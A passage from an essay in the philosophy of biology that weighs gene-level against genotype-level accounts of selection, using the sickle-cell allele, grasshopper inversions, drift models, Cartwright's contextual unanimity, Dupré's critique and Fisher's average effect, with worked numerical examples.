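Mating may not have been random either. Hoffmann and colleagues resampled the species, now called *Keyacris scurra*, for *An endangered flightless grasshopper with strong genetic structure maintains population genetic variation* (2021). At the six sites where they caught at least 16 grasshoppers, heterozygotes were between 4 and 16 per cent rarer than random mating would produce. Inbreeding may have been lower in White's time, because farming has since destroyed much of the habitat, but White already described the populations as tiny islands in 1956.

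Inbreeding makes homozygotes more common at birth, so the method overstates their viability. The error is greatest for homozygotes of rare forms. If 25 per cent of EF chromosomes are TD and inbreeding makes heterozygotes 10 per cent rarer, 8.1 per cent of newborns are TD/TD instead of 6.25 per cent, and the method overstates TD/TD viability by 30 per cent. Correcting all three EF genotypes in this way changes the BL/BL column from 0.834, 0.901 and 1.067 to about 0.81, 1.00 and 0.82.

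TD would still fail the test, because among BL/BL grasshoppers a first copy would raise fitness and a second would lower it. But this is ordinary heterozygote superiority, and the contrast between the left and right columns would be much weaker. The table illustrates a reversal well, but it is poor evidence that one occurred in these grasshoppers.

### Whether genotypes fail the same test

Defenders of genic selection have pressed an objection that follows from the grasshopper table. If S is disqualified because its effect varies with the partner allele, the genotype AS should be disqualified if its effect varies with something else. The evidence on whether a genotype's effect varies in this way is better for AS than for any grasshopper genotype.

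Haemoglobin contains two kinds of protein chain, alpha and beta. S is a version of the beta gene. Most people have two working alpha genes on each copy of another chromosome, and in the common form of alpha-thalassaemia one of the two is missing. Its absence mildly protects people with normal beta genes against malaria. Hedrick estimated relative survival for each combination of alpha and beta genes from death rates in a Kenyan study that Thomas Williams and colleagues published in 2005.

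| Chromosomes with a missing alpha gene | AA | AS | Effect of AS compared with AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 1 | +0.45 |
| One | 0.68 | 0.91 | +0.23 |
| Two | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 |

AS nearly doubles survival in the top row and lowers it in the bottom row, so on these figures it fails the uniform-effect test for the same reason S does.

The loss of protection is better established than the reversal. *Negative epistasis between α+ thalassaemia and sickle cell trait* (Penman, Habib and colleagues, 2011) reports that studies in Kenya and Ghana found much less protection in people who had inherited both conditions. *α+Thalassemia Antagonizes the Malaria-protective Effects of Sickle-Cell Trait* (Amaratunga and Fairhurst, 2014) describes children with both as unprotected. An AS child with no protection is as badly off as an AA child with normal alpha genes, which matches Hedrick's table,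 where both have a value of 0.55. The reversal appears only when these AS children are compared with AA children who also lack two alpha genes. That is the right comparison because the test holds everything else fixed, but the reversal depends on a difference between 0.55 and 0.70 in one population.

The geographic distribution of the two conditions is consistent with this interaction but doesn't show whether the effect reverses. Penman and colleagues argue that very high levels of alpha-thalassaemia, together with differences in exposure to malaria, can explain why S spread in some South Asian populations and not others. *Evolutionary history of sickle-cell mutation* gives a similar explanation for the near absence of S from Papua New Guinea, where almost everyone in some areas has alpha-thalassaemia. But S would decline in such places even if AS gave no advantage and did no harm, because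 SS would still be harmful.

In Hedrick's figures, the fitness of AS is also an average that changes with the make-up of the population. If mating is random and the alpha and beta genes are not associated, average survival is 1 for AS people and 0.55 for AA people when no chromosomes lack an alpha gene. The averages are 0.84 and 0.65 when half the chromosomes lack one, and 0.683 and 0.688 when 80 per cent do, so the AS advantage disappears. Sober and Lewontin had treated this kind of dependence as a sign that the fitness of S was an effect of selection, not a cause.

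The effect of S also depends on the parasite. *Plasmodium falciparum*, which causes the most dangerous form of malaria, has three places in its genome where one variant is associated with infections in people who carry S. *Malaria protection due to sickle haemoglobin depends on parasite genotype* compares Gambian and Kenyan children who had severe malaria with the general population. Carriers of S had about a hundredth of the usual risk of severe disease from parasites with none of the three variants (interval 0.007 to 0.03), but 0.83 of the usual risk from parasites with all three (interval 0.53 to 1.30).

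The estimates come from only 49 children with S, and the statistical model treated AS and SS alike. *Associations between the Plasmodium falciparum genome and sickle haemoglobin* reports that S is also associated with parasite genes in mild malaria in Ghana, so the pattern isn't confined to severe cases.

The parasite findings are less of a problem for AS than the alpha-thalassaemia findings. AS protects almost completely against some parasites and slightly or not at all against others, but there is no good evidence that it is harmful against any of them, so it could still pass under Sober's relaxed rule. Its average effect will still differ from place to place. If 15 per cent of severe cases among children without AS came from parasites with all three variants and the rest from parasites with none, carriers would have about 13 per cent of the usual risk. If the share were 60 per cent, carriers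 would have about 50 per cent of the usual risk. Each variant has a frequency of 10 to 20 per cent in Kenya, while in The Gambia two of them have frequencies of 25 to 60 per cent and the third is rare. Across Africa the variants are more common where S is more common, so the benefit of being AS may depend partly on how many neighbours carry S.

### What Sober and Lewontin can reply

One reply is that the test was always a matter of degree, and that AS comes closer to passing than S does. On Hedrick's figures, AS does come closer. Suppose half of the relevant chromosomes lack an alpha gene and S has a frequency of 16 per cent. AS is then harmful for a quarter of the people who have it. A copy of S is harmful in the 16 per cent of cases where its partner is another S, and in a quarter of the remaining 84 per cent, for a total of 37 per cent.

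Dividing a mixed group in any way produces parts that are, on average, at least as uniform as the whole. Going from S to its genotypes divides copies of S by partner allele, but dividing them by alpha genes, parasite or village would have a similar effect. The greater uniformity of AS is therefore not evidence that genotypes have a special causal standing.

Sober and Lewontin could instead accept that AS fails and say that selection acts on larger combinations, such as AS together with normal alpha genes. Their grasshopper example already supported this view, and Lewontin had long argued that interactions between loci are too important to treat as small corrections. But it is hard to know which genes to leave out. *Negative Epistasis between Sickle and Foetal Haemoglobin* (Mmbando, Mgaya and colleagues, 2015), a study of patients in Tanzania, suggests that protection also depends on how much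 foetal haemoglobin a person has. This is the main form before birth, and some people continue to produce larger amounts of it afterwards. Adding every gene that matters would eventually give a genotype that only one person has. If that person's surroundings were fixed too, the genotype would pass the test, but only because there would be nobody else in whom its effect could differ.

A better reply could draw on the suppressor case and treat infections with different parasites as different selection processes, or as different environments within which AS has a uniform effect. Biologists often reason this way. They accept that dark colouring helps moths in sooty woods even though it harms them in clean ones. But a defender of genic selection can do the same by treating the partner allele as part of the gene's environment. S is then uniformly helpful in the environment "next to an A" and uniformly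 harmful in the one "next to an S", at least while the alpha genes are normal.

To reject treating a partner allele as part of a gene's environment, Sober and Lewontin need to explain why a parasite can be part of it. One real difference is that, under random mating, the frequency of S determines how often a copy of S meets another S, so the spread of S changes the mix of contexts it encounters. Rainfall doesn't depend on the frequency of S, but the parasite variants might, if they have become common because S is common. Alpha genes are even harder to classify as environment, since they are inherited and reshuffled every generation, just as partner alleles are. The difference also concerns what makes the contexts change, and has little bearing on whether S affects survival within each of them.

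The regress objection therefore defeats the strong conclusion that genotypes are causes and genes are not, if the uniform-effect test is its only support. The test still rules out the claim that S is simply favoured or simply disfavoured where malaria is common. A defender of genic selection can avoid that claim by stating the effect of S separately for each partner allele. But this requires one value for S paired with A and another for S paired with S, which are the survival rates of AS and SS people under different names.

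## Checking whether gene-level and genotype-level models predict the same things

In *The Return of the Gene* (1988), the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher count everything outside a gene as part of its environment, including the partner allele. On this view, heterozygote superiority is an ordinary case of selection on genes whose success depends on their surroundings.

### The partner allele as environment

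Sterelny and Kitcher sorted copies of the gene instead of people. One group contains every copy, of either allele, that is paired with an S, and the other contains every copy paired with an A. Being an A is an advantage in the first group and, where malaria is common, a disadvantage in the second, so A passes the uniform-effect test within each group. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, quotes their summary: "The alleles form parts of one another's environments."

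In the population as a whole, A has an advantage when rare and a disadvantage when common, a pattern called frequency-dependent selection. Biologists accept this as real selection in many other cases, and Sterelny and Kitcher saw no reason to treat the sickle-cell case differently.

A critic can object that the average for A hides a reversal. Sterelny and Kitcher answered that the fitnesses of organisms are also averages over varied surroundings. Suppose that 90 per cent of the trees in a wood are sooty and the rest are clean, and that a moth has a 60 per cent chance of surviving on a tree that matches its colour and a 30 per cent chance on one that doesn't. Dark moths then survive 57 per cent of the time and pale moths 33 per cent. Dark colouring is harmful on the clean trees, but most biologists would still say that selection in this wood favours it. Anyone who accepts that average needs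 another reason to reject the average for A.

This treats genes and organisms equally, but it doesn't make the average for A informative. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, the two effects of A cancel out, so only the separate values show that children are dying of both malaria and anaemia.

### Two kinds of frequency dependence

Sober and Lewontin had already considered the appeal to frequency dependence in 1982. They contrasted the sickle-cell case with mimicry, where rarity itself matters. A harmless butterfly that looks like a poisonous one is fairly safe if the local birds have learned to avoid the pattern. When harmless butterflies become common, birds more often eat one without ill effects, so the pattern protects each butterfly less, even though the butterfly itself hasn't changed. In the standard sickle-cell model, the genotype fitnesses are constant, so Sober and Lewontin called the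 frequency dependence of S a mathematical device.

The difference is real, but it may not show up in allele frequencies alone. For example, two large, randomly mating populations could each have alleles A and a. In the first, heterozygotes have a fitness of 1 and both homozygotes 0.8, regardless of allele frequencies. In the second, parasites adapt to whichever allele is common, and heterozygotes have no special advantage. So each copy of an allele multiplies its carrier's fitness by 1 minus a fifth of that allele's frequency.

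| Population | Frequency of A | Fitness of AA | Fitness of Aa | Fitness of aa | Frequency of A in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heterozygote advantage | 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Rare-allele advantage | 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Heterozygote advantage | 60% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 58.9% |
| Rare-allele advantage | 60% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 58.9% |

The allele frequencies follow exactly the same path in both populations. Yet when A is at 50 per cent, selection is killing homozygotes in one population and is absent from the other. A biologist can't distinguish the populations using a single fitness value for each allele, but can with Sterelny and Kitcher's version, which gives an allele a separate value for each allele it may be paired with. With heterozygote advantage, a copy of A paired with another A always has a fitness of 0.8. With rare-allele advantage,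 its fitness falls from 0.81 to 0.77 as A rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

It is less clear that the distinction counts against genes, because mimicry can be treated the same way. Suppose a mimic survives 90 per cent of encounters with birds that have learned the pattern and 50 per cent with birds that haven't. When mimics are rare and 80 per cent of the birds have learned, mimics survive 82 per cent of encounters. When mimics are common and only 30 per cent have learned, they survive 62 per cent. A mimic's chance of surviving an encounter with each kind of bird is constant, and only the mix of birds changes, as the mix of partners does for S.

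The remaining difference is timing. A copy of S gets its partner at fertilisation, when the organism's life begins, whereas a butterfly meets birds during its life. The frequency of S therefore affects which genotypes are born but not the prospects of each genotype, while the frequency of mimics affects the prospects of an existing butterfly. This difference makes the frequency dependence of S spurious only if the prospects of organisms are what count, and a genic selectionist doesn't accept that.

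### Drift near the equilibrium

For more than twenty years both sides assumed that the two kinds of model predict the same allele frequencies and argued only about causes. Brandon and Nijhout (2006), in *The Empirical Nonequivalence of Genic and Genotypic Models of Selection*, rejected this assumption for finite populations. In these populations, allele frequencies also change by chance (genetic drift) because each generation carries only a sample of the previous generation's genes.

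The gene-level measure shows no selection at the equilibrium, so Brandon and Nijhout inferred that a genic model must predict drift there, whereas a genotypic model predicts that selection will keep the population near the equilibrium. If they are right, genic selectionism is wrong about observable facts, and one could refute it without a theory of causation.

They compared the strengths of selection and drift with a rule of thumb from population genetics. N is the effective size of the population, roughly the number of breeding adults, and s is the selection coefficient against each homozygote. Brandon and Nijhout said that selection dominates if 4Ns is at least 10, drift dominates if it is at most 0.1, and neither dominates in between. For the genic model they used the same cut-offs but replaced s with s*, the proportion by which the fitness of A falls short of the fitness of a. If p is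 the frequency of A,

s* = s(2p − 1)/(1 − s + ps).

If a population has 50 adults and both homozygotes have a fitness of 0.8, then s is 0.2 and 4Ns is 40, so selection dominates at every allele frequency under the genotypic rule. The table gives the results of the genic rule.

| Frequency of A | s* | 4Ns* | Dominant process by Brandon and Nijhout's genic rule | Expected frequency of A in the next generation |
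|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Drift | 50% |
| 51% | 0.004 | 0.9 | Neither | 50.9% |
| 60% | 0.043 | 8.7 | Neither | 58.9% |
| 70% | 0.085 | 17.0 | Selection | 68.1% |

The two rules disagree in the first three rows, but s and s* give the same values in the last column. The usual model of drift treats the next generation's 100 gene copies as independent random draws. From a starting frequency of 50 per cent, this gives a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in either case, so the two models agree about the next generation.

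The two models also agree about later generations, provided that the biologist recalculates s* whenever the allele frequency changes. If chance takes A to 60 per cent, s* becomes 0.043 and A's expected frequency falls. In the long run A fluctuates around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and fewer than one such population in 100 would lose an allele within 100 generations. If s* stayed at zero at every allele frequency, about 45 in 100 would lose one in that time. But a genic selectionist has no reason to keep s* at zero, because it is zero only when A is at exactly 50 per cent.

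Weinberger (2011), in *Is There an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?*, traced the apparent conflict to the cut-offs. Saying that selection "dominates" labels a prediction without adding a new one. A cut-off set for s must be converted before it is applied to s*, just as a speed limit in kilometres must be converted before it is compared with a speedometer in miles. With 50 adults, the cut-off of 4Ns = 10 corresponds to an s of 0.05. When A is at 60 per cent, that converts to an s* of 0.010. The actual s* is 0.043, above that cut-off, so selection dominates by the genic measure too.

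At exactly 50 per cent the conversion fails, because s* is zero whatever the value of s. A biologist who knew only s* couldn't tell how strongly selection would resist a departure from the equilibrium. Weinberger treats this as missing information, not a false prediction, but still thinks the genotypic model is better because it is more informative. He cites a case analysed by the geneticists Naoyuki Takahata and Masatoshi Nei in which, as in the two imaginary populations above, the same allelic fitnesses could result either from heterozygote superiority or from genotype fitnesses that change with frequency.

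Weinberger's reply succeeds against the argument from cut-offs. But a smaller difference remains, because drawing 100 gene copies independently isn't quite the same as drawing 50 adults with two copies each. Suppose many young are born, selection acts on them, and 50 of the survivors become the next adults. Selection has made heterozygotes more common among the survivors, and each heterozygote carries exactly one copy of each allele. This reduces the chance variation, so the standard deviation at an allele frequency of 50 per cent is 4.7 percentage points instead of 5.

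The gap is much larger in Sober and Lewontin's extreme example, where both homozygotes die. All 50 adults are then heterozygotes, so the frequency of A among them is exactly 50 per cent, with no chance variation. A model that contained only the equal fitnesses of the two alleles and drew copies independently would still give a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Brandon and Nijhout's conclusion therefore holds for a gene-level model this crude, but not for one that also records which allele each copy is paired with.

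### Where the gene-level values come from

Lloyd points out that, for a gene-level model that records each allele's partner, Sterelny and Kitcher calculate the fitness of A from the fitnesses of the genotypes AA and AS. In her view, calling these genotype fitnesses the values of A in two environments only renames parts of the genotypic model, so the result is not an independent alternative.

Lloyd makes the same objection to the philosopher Ken Waters's account of the mouse *t* allele, in which an allele's fitness depends on the allele it is paired with, the sex of the mouse and the make-up of the group. Waters's inclusion of the group draws on work by Lewontin and Dunn, who looked into group extinction because *t* was rarer than expected from its effects on sperm and male fertility. Lloyd asks how Waters could have known to include the group in a gene's environment without such work.

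This is a good objection to the 1990 claim by her opponents Kitcher, Sterelny and Waters that biologists who recognise several equally adequate descriptions can stop "quibbling about the real unit of selection". Someone still has to find out which surroundings affect an allele's success, and Waters, like Sterelny and Kitcher, proposed to do so with methods that others had developed to identify units of selection.

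The objection is weaker as an argument about causes. Astronomers calculate a planet's mass from the orbit of its moon, but the mass doesn't depend on the orbit. Similarly, a biologist may have to count AS and SS children to learn what effect an A allele has when paired with an S allele, but this doesn't settle whether the A allele made the difference.

Waters replied in 2005 that the information isn't exclusive to either kind of model, since genotypic models also use information from the level below. To calculate the next generation of genotypes, a biologist has to know how alleles separate when sperm and eggs form, and the usual half-and-half rule is wrong for *t*. Lloyd answered that the level at which biologists discovered a factor is what matters. But the order of discovery depends on the history of research and can't settle what affects the survival of mice, though it does show who deserves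 credit for the model.

### When allele frequencies are enough

Lloyd's 2005 paper also contains an argument from Lewontin that doesn't depend on where the values came from. To update an allele's average fitness, a biologist needs to know how often the allele occurs with each partner, and allele frequencies don't always provide this. Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman developed the point in *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation* (2008), where they call a set of variables dynamically sufficient if its present values, together with fixed quantities such as fitnesses, determine its values in the next generation.

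Allele frequencies are sufficient in the standard sickle-cell model, because under random mating they determine the genotype proportions among newborns.

Self-fertilisation breaks this link. If every plant fertilises itself and there is no selection, half of a heterozygote's offspring are heterozygotes and the rest are split equally between AA and aa. The share of heterozygotes therefore halves each generation while the allele frequencies stay the same. A population of only heterozygotes becomes 25 per cent AA, 50 per cent Aa and 25 per cent aa after one generation, and ends up half AA and half aa. The table shows what one round of selection would do at each of these stages if the fitnesses of AA, Aa and aa were 0.85, 1 and 0.2.

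| Share of AA, Aa and aa before selection | Frequency of a before selection | Frequency of a after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 50% | 39.3% |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 50% | 19.0% |

The allele frequency and the genotype fitnesses are the same in every row, but the results are very different, so no formula that uses only those inputs could give all three results.

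The same problem can occur with random mating, for example when fertility depends on the combination of the two parents' genotypes. It can also occur with parental care, which Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman analysed in 1978. Suppose that only AA parents help their young, which costs an AA individual 0.1 of its fitness and adds 0.4 to the fitness of each of its offspring. If 25 per cent of the parents are AA and 50 per cent are Aa, the frequency of A rises from 50 to 51.2 per cent. If 20 per cent are AA and 60 per cent are Aa, A also starts at 50 per cent but rises only to 50.7.

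These cases are evidence against a well-known claim by Lee Dugatkin and Kern Reeve (1994) that gene, individual, kin and group selection models are mathematically equivalent. They showed that in all four kinds of model, selection favours an allele if its frequency, totalled over all groups, is higher afterwards than before. Lloyd and colleagues object that this inequality doesn't explain why the frequency changes. The later frequencies are inputs to it, so a biologist who wants to predict them still has to know how they depend on genotypes, mating and group size.

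A genic selectionist can restore sufficiency by tracking how often each allele occurs with each partner. In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith built a model in which an allele has a separate fitness in each genotypic setting. Lloyd and colleagues reply that alleles don't have such fitnesses independently of genotypes. The frequencies raise a similar difficulty, because recording how often A occurs with a also records how common the genotype Aa is. This gene-level description always matches the genotypic one because it contains the same information.

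Genotype frequencies aren't always enough either. In a growing population, genotypes that breed early gain an advantage, because their offspring arrive while the population is still small and make up a larger share of it. In a shrinking population, late breeding is better. A biologist who knew the birth and death rates of each genotype at every age would still need to know whether the population was growing.

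### What matching predictions would settle

If two models give the same allele frequencies in every circumstance, data on allele frequencies can't support one over the other. But matching predictions don't show that both models identify causes. In the hitchhiking example, allele N's average fitness correctly predicted its spread, although N had no effect on any organism. Sober and Lewontin had conceded the genic model's predictions, so Weinberger's defence of those predictions doesn't answer their objection.

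Unequal predictions would not refute genic selection either. The self-fertilising plants show that allele frequencies can omit information a biologist needs. Genotype frequencies can too when a population is growing, but nobody concludes from this that genotypes have no effect on survival. Some philosophers, including Waters, conclude that gene-level and genotype-level descriptions can both be acceptable accounts of the same selection.

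The evidence that S protects children from malaria comes from comparing carriers with other children, and it doesn't depend on any prediction of the frequency of S.

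## Deciding whether an average effect can be a cause

Comparing carriers of S with other children gives an average effect. Some carriers benefit more than others, and a few may not benefit at all. A favourable average isn't enough to pass Sober and Lewontin's uniform-effect test. Three years before they published the test, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright proposed much the same condition for all causes. The objection to averages therefore depends largely on whether her condition is right.

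### Why a cause might have to work everywhere

*Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright 1979) starts from the fact that a cause can appear to prevent its effect. Suppose smoking causes heart disease, exercise prevents it, and the risks are as follows.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise | 10% | 5% |
| People who don't exercise | 40% | 30% |

If 90 per cent of smokers exercise and only 10 per cent of non-smokers do, 13 per cent of smokers get heart disease, compared with 27.5 per cent of non-smokers. Smoking seems to protect the heart, although it raises the risk both among people who exercise and among people who don't. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

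Cartwright's solution was to compare people only within groups whose members are alike in every other causal factor. On her principle, C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every such group, a condition called contextual unanimity.

The example supports only one of the principle's two requirements. It shows that we have to hold exercise fixed, but not that smoking must change the risk in the same direction in both rows. If half the whole population exercises, we can give each row a weight of one half for smokers and non-smokers alike. The average risk is then 25 per cent for smokers and 17.5 per cent for non-smokers, and the difference correctly measures smoking's average effect. Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, argues that philosophers of Cartwright's generation stressed probability raising in each context because they lacked an adequate theory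 of confounding, the mixing of one cause's effect with another's.

The hitchhiking allele N's favourable average is due to confounding, since it disappears once we hold the neighbouring allele B fixed. The sickle allele S, however, still affects survival when we hold its partner allele fixed.

Cartwright considered causes that interact, such as an acid and an alkali poison that can each kill when swallowed alone but may do no harm together. She treated this as three causal truths: acid without alkali causes death, alkali without acid causes death, and the two together do not. Sterelny and Kitcher treat S the same way when they divide alleles by partner. Cartwright, the leading defender of unanimity, had therefore already described a way for a genic selectionist to satisfy it.

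### Smokers whom smoking protects

The philosopher John Dupré attacked the unanimity condition in 1984 with an example that he restated in *Probabilistic Causality* (1990). In the example, smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 12 on average but lowers it for a small minority because of their constitution. The condition then implies that smoking doesn't, strictly speaking, cause the disease. Since nobody can rule out such a minority, nobody has good reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer, and Dupré remarked that philosophy would then have vindicated the tobacco industry's apologists.

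He proposed that a cause need only raise the probability of its effect in a fair sample, one that represents the whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* states this as a formula, in which B stands for each background context in turn:

Σ P(E | C and B) × P(B) > Σ P(E | not-C and B) × P(B).

Each side is an average risk, weighted by how common each context is in the population, as in the comparison of 25 with 17.5 per cent above.

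Ellery Eells, who defended unanimity, called average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept" and replied that causal claims are always about a particular population. In his view, smoking prevents cancer among the protected minority, causes it among everyone else, and is a "mixed" factor, neither positive nor negative, in the population as a whole.

Dupré answered that we would then hardly ever know which population our causal claims apply to, because we would first have to identify every factor that matters. Thirty-one yes-or-no factors give more than two billion combinations, and many of these would contain one person or nobody. If we count only the combinations that exist, the birth of one baby with an unusual constitution could make it false that smoking causes lung cancer.

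He also thought it arbitrary to give the direction of an effect so much more weight than its size. AS can count as an unmixed cause of survival however much its protection varies between malaria parasites, but a slight harm in one rare group would make it a mixed cause.

In Eells's best counterexample, smoking lowers the risk of a heart attack for people who exercise and raises it for those who don't. Suppose it lowers the risk by 2 percentage points for people who exercise and raises it by 10 for everyone else. If half the population exercises, smoking raises the average risk by 4 points. If 90 per cent do, smoking lowers it by 0.8 points. Dupré accepted that whether smoking causes heart attacks would then depend on how many people exercise. He pointed out that smoking might have protected everyone's heart if human biochemistry had been different, and he saw no reason why habits should matter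 less than biochemistry.

The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that this is a debate about how best to use the word "cause", since both sides agree about which factors are relevant and what they do. Dupré and Eells appear to agree on the facts about smokers, and Sober and Lewontin agree with their opponents about how AA, AS and SS children fare. Twardy and Korb argued in 2004 that defenders of unanimity wanted a group with no causally important differences left in it, and that unanimity was a poor substitute, because an effect can have the same direction throughout a very mixed group.

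Dupré's deeper complaint was that unanimity presupposes a finest level of description at which every factor has a single direction of effect, and he saw no reason to believe such a level exists. The search for a combination of genes in which AS has a uniform effect faced the same difficulty.

### A drug that harms some patients

Medical researchers routinely treat average effects as causal. For example, a new drug might raise the chance of survival from 70 to 80 per cent for each of 900 patients and lower it from 70 to 50 per cent for each of 100 others, with no way for doctors to tell the two kinds of patient apart. The average treatment effect across all 1,000 is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7 percentage points.

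Doctors can estimate this number by assigning the drug at random, which makes both kinds of patient about equally common in the treated and untreated groups. The number also has a causal meaning, since treating all 1,000 patients would produce about 70 more survivors than treating none. Yet the uniform-effect test, strictly applied, implies that the drug neither causes nor prevents survival. Few doctors would describe the drug that way, though they would want to identify the 100.

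An average effect applies to a particular group of patients. In the framework of the statistician Paul Holland (1986), every expected value is an average over a stated population. At a hospital where half the patients are of the second kind, the same drug would lower survival by 5 points.

An average effect can also be zero either because every individual effect is zero or because positive and negative effects cancel out. The blog post *In which I side with Neyman over Fisher* (2013) contrasts these two hypotheses about a treatment. The statistician Stephen Senn, whose comment prompted the post, thought that the second generally makes no sense. An exact balance would be a strange coincidence in a drug trial, but not at the sickle-cell equilibrium, where selection produces it.

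*Treatment effect* (2026) contrasts averages of this kind, which can be defined without a model, with the older practice of defining a treatment effect as a parameter of a statistical model. The sickle-cell calculation includes both kinds of quantity, since the selection coefficients s and t are parameters and the difference in fitness between S and A is an average.

### Fisher's two averages

The geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher defined two averages for an allele. Lee and Chow (2013) argue in *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* that he meant them to separate correlation from causation.

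The average excess of an allele is the mean trait value of its carriers, counting each carrier once per copy, minus the population's mean. When S is at 50 per cent under random mating, its carriers have a mean fitness of 0.6 and the population's mean is 0.7625, so the excess of S is −0.1625 and that of A is +0.1625. Fisher also used the term for the difference between the two alleles' excesses, here −0.325.

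The average effect of an allele is the slope of the straight line that best fits trait values plotted against the number of copies of the allele. If several loci affect the trait, they all go into the same regression. In the sickle-cell example, the slope is also −0.325.

The average excess and the average effect are equal under random mating, provided that the allele isn't associated with other genes or surroundings that affect the trait. Under inbreeding they differ, and with two alleles the excess is 1 + F times the effect. F is the inbreeding coefficient, which is zero under random mating and one when no heterozygotes are left.

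Lee and Chow give an example with two alleles, here called K and L. There are 40 KK, 40 KL and 20 LL individuals, so heterozygotes are rarer than under random mating. Changing a KK individual to KL adds 3 units to some trait, and changing KL to LL subtracts 2. Several averages seem to describe the effect of L:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average excess of L over K | 1.00 |
| Average effect, from the regression | 0.86 |
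| Change from replacing a random K with an L | 1.33 |
| Change from replacing a random L with a K | −0.50 |

The values in the last two rows differ in size because most copies of K are in KK individuals, where gaining an L helps, while half the copies of L are in LL individuals, where losing one also helps.

Fisher introduced the average effect by imagining one allele replaced with another, but the geneticist Douglas Falconer had noticed in 1985 that the regression doesn't generally match the effect of random replacement. Lee and Chow's explanation is that Fisher wanted the replacements to leave the population's way of combining alleles into genotypes unchanged. In the example, this requires four KK-to-KL changes for every three KL-to-LL changes. Seven replacements then add 4 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 6 units, or 6/7 each, which is the regression slope.

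The average excess of an allele generally isn't the change that substituting the allele would cause, as the example of the neutral allele N showed. The average effect is a better measure of that change, because a regression that includes both loci assigns the whole 0.1 to B and zero to N. But a regression can still mislead if carriers of an allele tend to live in better surroundings, so Lee and Chow prefer to define the average effect by the imaginary experiment.

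Even then, the answer applies only to a small change in a whole population. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, the average effect of S is zero, so replacing a few copies of A with S, spread over the genotypes as Fisher specified, would leave mean fitness almost unchanged. Replacing every A with S would make every child SS and cut mean fitness from 0.87 to 0.2. In one child, the effect of replacing A with S still depends on the partner allele.

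### What a comparison of siblings can estimate

Geneticists can't substitute alleles in people at random, but reproduction does something similar, because a parent with two different alleles passes on one or the other with equal probability. Family-based genetic studies use this randomness to separate the effect of a child's own alleles from the effects of the family's surroundings, and researchers often describe the result as an average causal effect.

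*Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* (Veller, Przeworski and Coop, 2024) shows that this isn't true in general. A parent with two identical alleles passes the same allele to every child, so the estimate comes only from the children of heterozygotes. If the allele has a different average effect in other children, the study can't detect the difference.

They illustrate this with a sample drawn equally from two populations in different environments, where an allele adds 1.1 units to a trait in the first and 0.9 in the second. The true average is 1. Suppose the allele has a frequency of 50 per cent in the first population and 10 per cent in the second. With random mating in each, half the parents in the first population are heterozygotes but only 18 per cent in the second, so the family estimate gives the first population too much weight and is about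 1.05. If the frequencies are 90 and 50 per cent instead, the estimate is about 0.95, even though the allele's effect in each environment is the same as before.

Imaginary gene editing gives different answers again. If the allele's frequency is 50 per cent in one environment and 10 per cent in the other, adding it to a random gene copy that lacks it raises the trait by 0.97, while removing it from a random copy that has it lowers the trait by 1.07. The results differ because the two kinds of copy occur in different mixes of environments. Averaging the two effects, weighted by how common each kind of copy is, gives the true average of 1.

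These discrepancies are small, and Veller and colleagues expect them to be smaller than the confounding in ordinary population studies. They also think a family estimate for one locus has a clear causal meaning, as an average effect among the children of heterozygotes.

Polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many loci to predict a trait, are a harder case. Each locus has its own set of heterozygous parents, so the slope relating the score to the trait within families is generally not an average effect for any identifiable group of people. Veller and colleagues call it a "strangely weighted average" across loci and families. The slope regains a causal meaning if each family's environment strengthens or weakens the effects of all loci by the same factor and the score's weights are proportional to the true effects. Even then, families with more genetic variation count for more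 in the average.

A family study doesn't rule out hitchhiking either. If N and B were close to each other on a chromosome, siblings would usually inherit them together, and B's effect would show up as N's.

Each part of a sum can therefore be causal even if the sum is not the effect of anything one could do. Unlike a polygenic score, an allele's average fitness corresponds to a definite substitution of one allele for another, provided that mating is random and no other causes are associated with the allele.

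### Grue emeralds and a ball pushed two ways

Sober and Lewontin supported their view of averages with two analogies, one of which uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. All emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but the two words lead to different expectations about emeralds first examined after the date. A word can thus have an exact definition and fit every observation to date, but still be a bad one to use in explanations.

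The average fitness of S can mislead in a similar way once conditions change, but the resemblance is limited. Nothing about emeralds determines the date in the definition of "grue", whereas the weights in the average are the real frequencies of the partner alleles. A biologist who knows the genotype fitnesses can work out how those frequencies will change. Goodman also showed that someone who started with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", could define "green" in terms of them, but genotype fitnesses can't generally be recovered from average fitnesses. The analogy establishes that a definition isn't enough to make something a cause, which the neutral allele N shows more simply.

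In the other analogy, one force pushes a billiard ball north and another pushes it west. If the forces are 3 and 4 newtons, the net force is 5 newtons, roughly north-west. Sober and Lewontin considered the two pushes the real causes and the net force a quantity calculated from them. They viewed an allele's fitness the same way, as a quantity calculated from the fitnesses of genotypes.

Cartwright held the opposite view, arguing in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* that only the net force occurs and that the component forces are there only in a metaphorical sense. John Stuart Mill had said that each component has its full effect, so that a body pushed north and east travels as far in each direction as the separate forces would have carried it. Cartwright replied that a body moving north-east never travels due north. A body pulled left and right by equal forces stays still, although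 on Mill's view it has moved several feet both ways.

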